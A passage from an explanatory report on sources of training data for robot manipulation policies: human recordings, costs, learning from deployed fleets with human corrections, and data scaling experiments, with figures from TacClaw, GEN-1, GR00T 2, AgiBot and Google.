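Tₜ is the current pose, and aᵢ is the pose i steps later, relative to Tₜ. If the person moved the gripper 10 cm forward in one second, the action is 10 cm forward, wherever in the room they stood. The robot makes the same movement from its own starting position, using inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles.

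People can also make movements that a particular robot arm can't follow. In *TacClaw-Infinity*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filter these movements out of over 10,000 hours of data they recorded with a similar gripper. For each recorded pose, a program looks for joint angles within the arm's limits and calculates where they would put the gripper. If the gripper would be more than 5 mm or 3° off, the arm cannot reach the pose.

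A second test looks for poses that the arm can reach but where it moves badly, as when its elbow is almost straight. It uses the ratio

η = σ_min ÷ σ_max

where σ_min and σ_max are how far the gripper moves in its hardest and easiest directions for joint movements of the same size. If η is below 0.04, the same joint movement carries the gripper at least 25 times less far in the hardest direction than in the easiest.

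Two of the three robots tested could reach 97% and 95% of the recorded moments with both arms, and the third, which could also move its body, reached all of them. Joint limits therefore rule out little of this data. But both tests covered only positions, not speed, and Ohkawa and colleagues had to slow down their own gripper recordings before robots could follow them safely.

### What each device leaves out

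A handheld gripper restricts people to two fingers. Gloves that measure how far each finger bends, worn with wrist trackers, can record the whole hand. A head-mounted camera leaves the hands free, but software has to estimate the hand positions from video.

| Device | Records | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld gripper | gripper's path and opening, close-up video | contact forces, the robot's joint angles |
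| Glove and wrist tracker | finger angles, wrist path | contact forces, the surroundings |
| Head camera | video of both hands, estimated finger positions | contact forces, fingers hidden behind objects |

Extra sensors can fill some of these gaps, but none of the devices can record a robot's motor limits when no robot is present. O'Shei (2026) makes this point about human video in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

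Zhu and colleagues added touch sensing with TacClaw, a gripper whose fingertip sensor measures pressure and sideways force up to 120 times a second. They also changed the mechanism so that the person's fingers push directly on the jaws. In a test with nine blindfolded people, the lightest contact they could feel averaged 11.6 grams of force with TacClaw, 50 with UMI's trigger and 204 with a gripper worn on finger loops. People adjust their grip by feel, so recordings made with a trigger probably show firmer grips than a delicate object needs.

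The team then trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and StarVLA, on three two-armed tasks, using 1,600 recordings of each task. They tested each version on three types of robot, with 50 attempts per task, and used no demonstrations from those robots. The table gives averages over the three types of robot.

| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with touch | StarVLA | StarVLA with touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
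| Stacking cups | 86% | 91% | 79% | 77% |
| Sorting bottles | 43% | 88% | 46% | 89% |
| Wiping a vase | 21% | 43% | 13% | 52% |

Touch made little difference to stacking cups, which a robot can do by sight. It roughly doubled success at sorting bottles, which the robot has to judge partly by feel. Zhu and colleagues report the best of three saved versions of each policy, which slightly inflates all the figures, but this effect is far too small to explain gaps of over 40 points.

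TacClaw's portability also helped make the data more varied. The team sent 200 of the grippers to more than 20 organisations, which used them in homes, shops and factories, and outdoors. In 300 hours of recordings where people chose their own tasks, a sample from many sites contained about 200 more combinations of action and object than a sample from one site.

### EgoVerse: the same tests in several laboratories

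Most studies of human recordings use one robot in one laboratory. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues repeated their tests in different laboratories with three robots. Two were pairs of the same model of arm, mounted differently, and the third was a humanoid with fingered hands. Their dataset has 1,362 hours of first-person video from 2,087 people. University laboratories recorded with 75-gram camera glasses, companies used their own head-mounted cameras, and anyone else can contribute with an iPhone on a head strap.

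Software estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand. The camera turns whenever the person looks around, so a hand that stays still can seem to move. To correct this, the team converts each future hand position pₜ₊ᵢ into the camera's view at the current moment:

aᵢ = Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊ᵢ pₜ₊ᵢ

The calculation is the same as for the handheld gripper, except that T is the pose of the head camera. The team then trains one policy on both human and robot recordings.

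For each task, the robots had 150–300 demonstrations of their own. Adding human recordings improved performance by up to 30%, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but the robot with side-mounted arms got worse at bagging groceries. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that this robot's build had forced its operators to do the task differently from the people in the recordings.

The improvement also depended on some human recordings that closely matched the robot's task and surroundings. Neither eight hours of varied recordings nor the matched recordings helped much alone. When two hours of matched recordings were included, adding two hours of varied ones helped, and adding eight hours helped more. A laboratory that downloads a large human dataset may therefore still need to record people at its own workbench.

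### GEN-1: half a million hours without a robot

In April 2026, Generalist reported that it had pretrained its GEN-1 model on more than half a million hours of data from cheap devices that people wore during ordinary activities. The pretraining data contained no robot recordings. For each task it reported, the company then used about one hour of robot data, from which the model had to learn both the task and the robot's body.

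| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-0 is the company's model from five months earlier, for which it had reported a scaling law. The version without pretraining has the same design as GEN-0, so the rise from 19% to 64% between them is the best measure of what the human recordings contributed. The further rise to 99% has several possible causes, because GEN-1 had more data and computing power and also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model.

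The robots also worked for long periods without help, for example folding 200 boxes or packing 1,800 blocks in a row. A policy with a 99% success rate would fold 200 boxes without a failure only 13% of the time and would almost never pack 1,800 blocks without one. The real success rate may have been higher, or the robots may have recovered from some failures by themselves. The company may also have picked its best runs.

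GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for both GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. Generalist attributes this partly to practice on the robot and partly to pretraining data of people working at natural speed. The finished policies could work faster than the demonstrations they learned from.

Generalist chose the tasks and acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99%. All three tasks in the table involve repeating one job on similar objects, which suits a factory, so they are weak evidence of how GEN-1 would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

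### NVIDIA's million hours

NVIDIA has also invested heavily in human recordings. NVIDIA (2026) called human data "the most scalable source of robot intelligence" when it released its robot model GR00T N1.7 in April. In November it released 100,000 hours of Human-1M, a million-hour collection of first-person video with head and hand tracking and written descriptions. The company is keeping the rest private, according to O'Shei.

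O'Shei argues that recording this much by teleoperation would take a fleet of robots decades, but the time depends on the size of the fleet. A centre with 150 robots, each producing three and a half usable hours a day, 250 days a year, could record 100,000 hours in about nine months and a million in under eight years. Such totals are still much easier to reach by recording people.

The same month, NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 in a blog post, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). GR00T 2 predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions, so it can learn from video that has no robot commands. Yi (2026) reports on the Chinese business site Huxiu that its pretraining used 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In one experiment, using more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

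GR00T 2 can also learn a task from people and then do it with a robot that was never used to demonstrate that task. After only human demonstrations of the task, it lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65% of attempts. After people demonstrated with a handheld gripper, a robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts. The robots still needed some general recordings of their own movements.

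### What an hour of footage costs

Filming an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan ($15), and preparing it for training costs another 500 to 700 yuan ($74–103), according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). EconoTimes took these figures from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which got them from an unnamed industry expert. They are one person's estimate, and other suppliers' costs could be very different.

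The capture figure is plausible. Scroll reports that one stay-at-home mother in China earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour for filming her chores six hours a day. That would leave 80 yuan for equipment, management and rejected recordings.

The preparation figure is harder to explain, because the computing can be cheap. For *EgoSteer*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned first-person videos from 12 existing datasets into 9,606 hours of training data. The earlier method they built on took 95 seconds to reconstruct the camera and hand movements in a 15-second clip. Their software took 11.5 seconds, which works out to about 45 minutes for an hour of video. If one processor does the work and rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $1.50.

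Human labor probably accounts for much of the remaining cost. Zhu and colleagues had an AI model describe the steps in their recordings, but only about 83% of a sample passed a manual check, and they sent the tasks with errors back to human annotators. Buyers also add to the cost. They may specify the lighting, the background or particular movements, as EconoTimes reports, and exclusive contracts can stop a supplier from selling the same footage twice.

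An hour of human footage costs 600 to 800 yuan, including preparation. That is within the range of Chinese prices for an hour of robot trajectories, which the newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* puts at 500 to 1,000 yuan. But robot data may cost more to produce than it sells for, as the article suggests that robot-data centres may be selling at a loss. It estimates that labour alone costs AgiBot 265 to 2,244 yuan per hour of data. Collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan per hour of their shift, so even the lowest estimate implies at least ten paid hours for each hour recorded. The Hubei trainer who gets three and a half usable hours from an eight-hour day may be unusually productive.

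An hour of human recording may still be better value, because it usually contains more finished tasks. At ChinaTalk's rates, capturing a million hours would cost about $15 million and preparing them another $74–103 million. A company collecting that much would have a strong reason to automate the preparation.

### Replacement or final stage?

Generalist presents GEN-1 as proof that a robot can perform very reliably without a large teleoperation dataset. Zhong and colleagues also pretrain on human video, but they consider teleoperation necessary because a robot's cameras and joints differ too much from a person's eyes and hands. Scroll reports that Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, considers it "very unproven" that either kind of data can produce robots that work anywhere.

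The four projects below all rely mainly on recordings of people, but they use very different amounts of robot data.

| Project | Human recordings | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| TacClaw tests | 1,600 episodes per task | none from the robots tested |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 hours | about 1 hour per task |
| EgoSteer | 9,606 hours | 187 hours, plus corrections |
| GR00T 2 | 413,000 hours | 23,500 hours |

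The TacClaw tests are the strongest evidence for full replacement, but their conditions were favourable. People recorded the exact tasks that the robots later did, and they used a gripper instead of bare hands. At the dataset's average of 36 seconds per episode, 1,600 episodes take 16 hours per task, much more than GEN-1's one hour on the robot. Developers also usually start with a version of π0.5 that Physical Intelligence has already trained on other robots' demonstrations, so teleoperation may have contributed to that model's results.

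Projects that start from video of bare hands have still used robot data. After pretraining, Zhong and colleagues recorded 187 hours of teleoperation covering 193 tasks, then had people correct the policy while it ran. The finished system succeeded 75% of the time across 45 tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of human video, then added matched human and robot demonstrations and further robot training. EconoTimes points out that the *EgoScale* results therefore don't show what human video can do alone.

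The final stage can be very short for a new task if the model has already learned to control the robot. Yi reports that GR00T 2 averaged 40% success on 50 tasks the robot had never done, and 95% after five demonstrations of each, which took less than three minutes to record. Teleoperation here mostly teaches the model how a particular body moves, while human recordings supply much of the knowledge about tasks. Human recordings therefore don't seem to have fully replaced teleoperation in current systems.

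Even a short stage of robot data collection can require many hours when it is repeated across tasks and robots. At one robot-hour per task, teaching 1,000 tasks to ten types of robot separately would take 10,000 robot-hours, nearly three times as many as ABC-130K contains. GR00T 2's 23,500 hours of teleoperation make up only about 5% of its pretraining data, but that is more than six times the size of ABC-130K. Human recordings have reduced teleoperation's share of the data without necessarily reducing the number of teleoperation hours that companies record.

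Robots could also do more of the final stage themselves. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used human videos to train a policy, a world model and a third model that estimates how close the scene is to success. When the robot failed, the models generated and ranked corrections, and the results were used in the next round of training. Average success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention.

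## Robots that learn from the work they are deployed to do

A working robot already produces camera images, joint readings and commands, so a company can store them as training data while the robot earns money. Google began trying this in its offices in 2021, and several companies now rely on it. But much of the published evidence comes from robots practising at purpose-built stations, and results from real workplaces are hard to interpret.

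### From one robot's mistake to a new policy for all

The usual cycle has four steps:

1. Every robot runs the same policy and records each attempt.
2. A person or a program marks the attempt as a success or a failure. If someone took over, the file shows when they did so and how they moved the robot.
3. The robots upload their recordings to a central server, which retrains the policy on all of them.
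4. The server sends the new policy to the whole fleet, and the robots carry on working.

Companies often call this a *data flywheel*, because better robots should win more work and so record more data. The length of the cycle varies. Google's team retrained its policy about once a week, while the system in *SOP* (2026), a paper from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, usually sends its robots a new version within seconds or tens of seconds.

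AgiBot published a sample of such data in August 2026. It covers 14 tasks, including plugging in network cables and unlocking a door with a key. According to Ziniu News's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026), it combines demonstrations, the policy's own successes and failures, and attempts in which a person took over. The takeover recordings include what the robot was doing beforehand and the correction. TMTPost's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD第三期强化学习数据集* reports that the first release has 11,430 trajectories and more than 98,000 labels for important moments.

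### How a takeover becomes training data

Demonstrations cover only the situations that skilled operators get into. Suppose a policy trained only on demonstrations makes a small mistake in one step out of 1,000, on average, and can't recover because no demonstration started from the resulting situation. It has a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without a mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

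1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain and repeat.

If a policy departs from the expert with probability ε at each of T steps, the worst-case total error of plain imitation grows in proportion to εT², because an early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. With DAgger, it grows in proportion to εT if the expert could recover quickly from a single mistake. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, εT² is 1,000 and εT is 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

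Step 3 is difficult for robot arms because few people could look at a photograph and name the next 14 joint positions. A later version, HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), has a person watch the robot and take over when it is about to fail, and uses the person's movements as the answers.

The SOP team compared practice with human corrections to recording more demonstrations. The starting policy restocked grocery shelves with about 57% success. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised this to 61%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. The team probably used four robots, which would be about 12 robot-hours. This is strong evidence that corrections helped more per hour than demonstrations for a policy at that level, although a person also had to watch the robots.

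### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses software to assign human supervisors to robots, because watching every robot all the time would cancel much of the advantage of a large fleet. At every time step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. A supervisor stays for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

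The preferred scoring rule gives priority to robots that have stopped working, then to robots that are uncertain what to do, then to robots at risk of getting stuck. For example, a supervisor would first help a robot that has dropped its object out of reach, then one facing a scene unlike its training data, then one carrying a cup near the edge of a table. To measure uncertainty, the software trains several networks on different parts of the data and checks how much their actions differ.

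Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots idle because resetting them takes a supervisor's time without producing a demonstration. Steering a robot whose policy is uncertain does produce data, which can improve the whole fleet.

Hoque and colleagues judge a rule by its return on human effort:

return = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

where N is the number of robots and M the number of supervisors. In their experiments, the preferred rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. They simulated 100 robots, but their test on real hardware had only four arms pushing blocks, with two people helping over the internet. One person for every two arms is far from the ratio that a commercial fleet would need.

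### Google's waste-sorting robots

Google's offices have waste stations with separate bins for recycling, compost and landfill, and people often use the wrong one. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao et al., 2023) describes a fleet of one-armed wheeled robots that drove to the stations and moved misplaced items to the right bin.

The robots learned with a version of QT-Opt, the method from Google's arm farms, and received a reward only for correctly moving a misplaced item. People labelled the results from photographs. Like the arm-farm teams, Herzog and colleagues started with easier tasks and a script that grasped objects about 20% of the time. They also used simulation.

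The training set contains 9,527 robot-hours, and most of the attempts came from a room of practice stations. The last row of the table is based on an assumed 21 working days a month.

| | Practice stations | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 20 | 23 |
| Waste stations | 20 | 30 |
| Collection period | 4 months | 14 months |
| Attempts | 540,000 | 32,500 |
| Attempts per robot per working day | 321 | 5 |

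The offices supplied less than 6% of the attempts. At about a minute per attempt on average, each office robot recorded roughly five minutes of sorting a day. The robots could sort only what people had thrown away, and people threw away much less during the pandemic.

The offices were more useful as a source of realistic problems. Herzog and colleagues rebuilt the most common office scenes at the practice stations, where staff shuffled the waste several times a day and the robots could try each scene repeatedly. In tests there, a policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of misplaced objects, while one also trained on all the real data sorted 84%. For scenes with unfamiliar objects, results improved most when the team went from using half of the real data to using all of it.

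In the offices, the team weighed the misplaced waste before and after the robots' visits:

| Period | Station visits | Reduction in misplaced waste |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 – February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 – April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| May – August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The robots were facing a harder job, which makes them appear to have got worse. More people had returned to the offices, and they left overflowing bins, tightly packed items and packaging too large for the gripper. The team was also changing the policy during the project. When the team set up the same kind of scene at the practice stations and in the offices, the robots succeeded 92.7% and 93% of the time respectively, so the buildings made little difference.

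These field figures are good evidence of what the robots achieved in ordinary use, at least in the last period, which had enough visits to be informative. They don't isolate the effect of retraining, because the policy and the waste changed at the same time. The same problem arises when a company updates its model, replaces its grippers and adds new customers, then reports that its robots have become more reliable. A company could isolate the effect of a new model by assigning the old and new versions at random to the same sites during the same weeks. Herzog and colleagues made their controlled comparisons at the practice stations instead.

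### Recap: using the bad attempts as well

Human corrections can prevent large mistakes, but they do little to make a robot faster, and their quality varies. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, therefore also train on what the robot does by itself. Their method at Physical Intelligence, Recap, works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and may step in to correct it.
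2. A second network, the *value function* V, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, so 100 remaining steps give V = −100, and a failed attempt gets a large penalty.
3. The program calculates whether each group of actions went better or worse than expected:

   advantage = rewards during those actions + V(afterwards) − V(before)

4. It labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
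5. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, the program always gives it the "positive" label.

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps while the robot is folding a shirt, and ten steps later it predicts 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so those actions saved 20 steps. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the estimate had risen to 130, the advantage would have been −10 − 130 + 100 = −40. The policy can learn from the actions that crumpled the shirt without imitating them, because the label marks them as bad.

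Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Adding data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly needed more data. Each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second.

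In another test, each attempt started with a shirt placed so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. These gains are large for a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, but the model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The finished policies made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. During training, however, people had to label the robot's attempts and reset the scene, so a customer could not leave it to improve on its own.

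### AgiBot's fleets, from 4 robots to 96

AgiBot has published three studies of fleet learning in 2026. The first, SOP, trained a grocery-restocking policy for three hours with one, two or four robots. The last column shows the time multiplied by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 | 174 |
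| 2 | 88.7% | 127 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 | 287 |

Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one and used 65% more robot time to reach the same level, although the paper describes the speed-up as nearly linear. A larger fleet also reached a higher success rate.

The second study, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained one policy on 16 robots doing eight tasks, such as restocking a freezer and brewing tea. Each run lasted four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The average score was 0.76 after imitation learning, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored data, and 0.95 after the robots had practised with the new method. More than half of the gain therefore came before the robots began practising. Practice helped most on the long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

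The third and largest study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI carried it out with AgiBot. The method is closer to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning, because the policy copies the robots' own successful attempts. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches the stored successes for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on the closest matches, usually ten, which show how other attempts got through the same difficulty.

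In the main task, a robot puts a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box and closes it. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day, and the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Each rate was measured over 120 attempts on two robots that had not supplied any training data. The 95% confidence intervals are 71% to 86% before and 94% to 99.5% after, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 16 robots instead of 96, the final rate was 86.7%.

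Each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much data as 16. The comparison shows that a bigger fleet helped, but not how much of the improvement came from more data and how much from more varied robots and work stations.

Small fleets could make the policy worse. With eight robots, it ended below its starting level at packing phones and assembling a stool. With 16 robots and no search for matching moments, phone packing fell to 64.2% even though the policy trained only on successes, so the result also depended on which successes it trained on.

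The robots improved more from human corrections than from their own experience. Across five tasks, their average success rate was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections, and 97.3% after they had also learned from their own experience. Staff also marked every outcome and reset every scene. All the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch, and an average of 65 of the 96 were working at any one time during the rest of the day.

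Hardware and software faults caused little of this idle time. The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots, but these took up only 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working. If every robot had stopped for ten minutes after each fault, the fleet would have lost about a quarter of its attempts.

AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). The experiment used only 0.6% as many, so the supply of robots probably did not limit its size. The need for staff at the stations is a more likely limit.

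### Goldberg's case for engineering first

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots should start doing paid work before anyone has solved general-purpose robot learning. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), he argues that general-purpose robots will need far more data than teleoperation can supply, and estimates that collecting it by teleoperation would take 100,000 years at current rates. He considers simulation and internet video too imprecise to fill the gap. He thinks robots at work could supply better data, but general-purpose robots do not yet exist to collect it.

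Goldberg proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, such as sorting parcels. Engineers can combine learned components with conventional ones, such as inverse kinematics and motion planning, and test or replace each part separately. This should make the robot reliable enough for a customer to pay for it. The data it records at work then improves its performance and helps it learn related skills. Goldberg expects policies learned entirely from data to overtake the engineered systems eventually.

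The main example is Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels for paying customers and recorded about 193,000 robot-hours (22 years) of data, 54 times as many hours as ABC-130K. Ambi used these recordings for its PRIME-1 model.

Data from deployed robots can lack variety because the robots repeat narrow tasks. ABC-130K covers 195 tasks, while Ambi's machines have mostly done one. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots need variety in tasks, objects and places, and that companies save little data from today's industrial robots partly because welding and painting hardly vary.

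The disagreement is therefore about how far a robot can get by moving from each job to a similar one. Ambi has gone from sorting parcels to stacking them, which Goldberg describes as a very different skill. This is encouraging, but Goldberg does not compare a stacking policy trained with the sorting data to one trained without it. Even if the sorting data helped, folding clothes has much less in common with stacking parcels than sorting does.

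Engineered robots may also record a narrow range of movements. If a motion planner always approaches a parcel the same way, the data has the same weakness as QT-Opt's scripted attempts in simulation. A company could reduce the problem by letting a learned policy handle some parcels, if its customers tolerated a few more mistakes.

### Reliable robots produce fewer failures

A robot good enough for paid work rarely shows its owner what it can't do. The number of failures it records is

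failures per hour = attempts per hour × (1 − success rate)

For a robot that makes 60 picks an hour, the yield falls quickly:

| Success rate | Failures per robot-hour | Robots needed for 60 failures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.6 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.006 | 10,000 |

Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, a fleet must be ten times as large to produce as many failures. In AgiBot's phone-packing experiment, 9,834 attempts would include about 2,000 failures at the starting policy's success rate, but only about 160 at the final policy's. The remaining failures are also likely to be more unusual, so a company may need several examples of each kind before it can correct them.

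Working faster offsets some of the decline, because the robot makes more attempts. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines drop a few parcels an hour. At about 520 parcels an hour, three drops would mean a success rate of 99.4%, but each machine would still record five times as many failures as the 99% robot in the table.

Yao Maoqing, an AgiBot executive, said at a forum in July that the company's robots on an electronics production line in Nanchang had completed nearly 65,000 operations over six days in 2026, with 99.99% success (Dong, 2026, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*). These figures imply six or seven failures, or about one a day for the whole line.

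The same run is much better evidence of reliability than a laboratory test. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take 50 hours at 60 picks an hour. A standard test of 120 attempts is too short to distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.9%. However, the Nanchang figure comes from the company and applies to one set of jobs at one factory.

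Companies can recreate rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen again. Google's team copied difficult office scenes at its practice stations, and Amin and colleagues began each attempt with the shirt in the position that caused trouble. Ma Yecheng, co-founder of the American startup Dyna Robotics, explained at the July forum that the company uses a model to detect when a working robot has entered an abnormal state, then collects examples of recovery from that state. One failure at a customer's site can lead to hundreds of practice attempts, although people have to recreate the situation each time.

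## What experiments show about the value of more data

A policy improved more with 96 AgiBot robots than with 16, but the larger fleet's recordings were both more numerous and more varied. Scaling experiments try to separate the effects of quantity and variety. In the best of these, data from new places and with new objects keeps helping, while more recordings in the same place soon stop helping. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about how much data a reliable general-purpose robot would need.

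### How a scaling experiment works

1. Researchers divide a dataset into parts of growing size, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 demonstrations, with each part containing the smaller ones.
2. They train the same model separately on each part.
3. They test every trained version on the same tasks, preferably with objects and places absent from the training data.
4. They plot the results against the amount of data and fit a curve.

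The curve is often a *power law*:

error = β × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data, β sets the starting level and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), so halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The table shows what this would mean for a dataset the size of ABC-130K (3,553 hours), at the earlier estimate of $75 an hour for an American operator and robot.

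| α | Data needed to halve the error | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 14,000 | $1.1 million |
| 0.25 | 16 times as much | 57,000 | $4.3 million |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 3.6 million | $273 million |

Each further halving requires multiplying the data by the same factor. At α = 0.1, two halvings would take about a million times the original data.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), an analysis of 327 papers, finds that robot performance generally follows power laws in data, model size and computing power. Those papers used very different tasks and measures, so their average result is little help in planning a particular dataset. According to *Physical AI*, experiments that vary one factor at a time give the clearest evidence, but they are still rare.

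Even in a controlled experiment, average success can rise steadily with more data while results under a particular test condition are erratic. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on a quarter, half and all of their AXIS data, and its average success rose at every step. With the cameras moved, however, success was 72.5% without AXIS data, 77.5% with a quarter of it, 68.8% with half and about 88% with all of it.

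### New places help more than repeated attempts

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on a real robot. In one of their two main tasks, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug as if pouring and sets it on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

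Testers gave each step of a task up to 3 points, which the team converted to a score between 0 and 1. The team shuffled the policies before each round so that the testers did not know which one they were scoring. It used more training steps for larger datasets, about nine times as many for the largest as for the smallest, so that every policy could finish learning.

The team varied the number of objects in one place, the number of places with one object, and the number of pairs, where each new place came with a new object. Each count ran from 1 to 32. The gap between the score and a perfect 1 roughly followed a power law in all three cases, with these exponents:

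| What increased | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Pairs of place and object | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Halving the gap therefore took 2.3 to 4.4 times as many objects, places or pairs. These curves are steep compared with those in the first table, but each is based on only six points.

Scores did not keep improving when demonstrations were added without more variety in places and objects. With 64 sets of objects in 16 places, the pouring score was 0.76 after training on 200 demonstrations and 0.73 after training on 6,400. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair.

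The raw scores also allow a comparison at a fixed total. Every row below uses about 450 demonstrations.

| Pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

This is strong evidence that a collector should move on well before recording 100 attempts at the same task in one place. DROID averages about 135 demonstrations per scene, but these cover many tasks, so its operators probably seldom recorded as many as 50 of one task in a scene. A robot on a desk is also harder to move than a handheld gripper, which would justify staying somewhat longer.

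Lin and colleagues then applied their rule of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people recorded all the data in one afternoon. The policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects, though success in individual places ranged from 60% to 100%.

All four tasks are short, and Lin and colleagues expect harder ones to need more than 50 demonstrations per pair. Each policy also learned only one task. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tests pretraining on many tasks, using increasingly large subsets of AgiBot World that keep its variety of tasks. The gap to a perfect score again followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data, with a correlation of −0.99. The fit includes a model without pretraining. Because the power law has no finite value at zero data,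 the researchers plotted this model at the number of fine-tuning demonstrations, and this choice affects the exponent.

Choosing better recordings can also substitute for collecting more. *Physical AI* describes CUPID, a method that estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the trained policy. In simulation, training on the best third or less of the data matched the state of the art. A curve of performance against the number of recordings may therefore partly reflect how much of the dataset is redundant or harmful.

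### GEN-0: a law without a published exponent

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a scaling law for a far larger collection, 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects. The company pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the error in predicting the next action for all 16 sets.

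Model size also mattered. Versions with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A team testing only the small model might have concluded that more data was useless. With their data held fixed, Lin and colleagues raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90 by using a larger vision network, but enlarging the part of the model that generates movements did not help.

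Generalist also tested the policies on real robots, and the testers did not know which model was running. With only 5.6 hours of task data, more pretraining led to higher average success. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. Pretraining had made task data more useful, but having about 100 times as much of it still helped a great deal.

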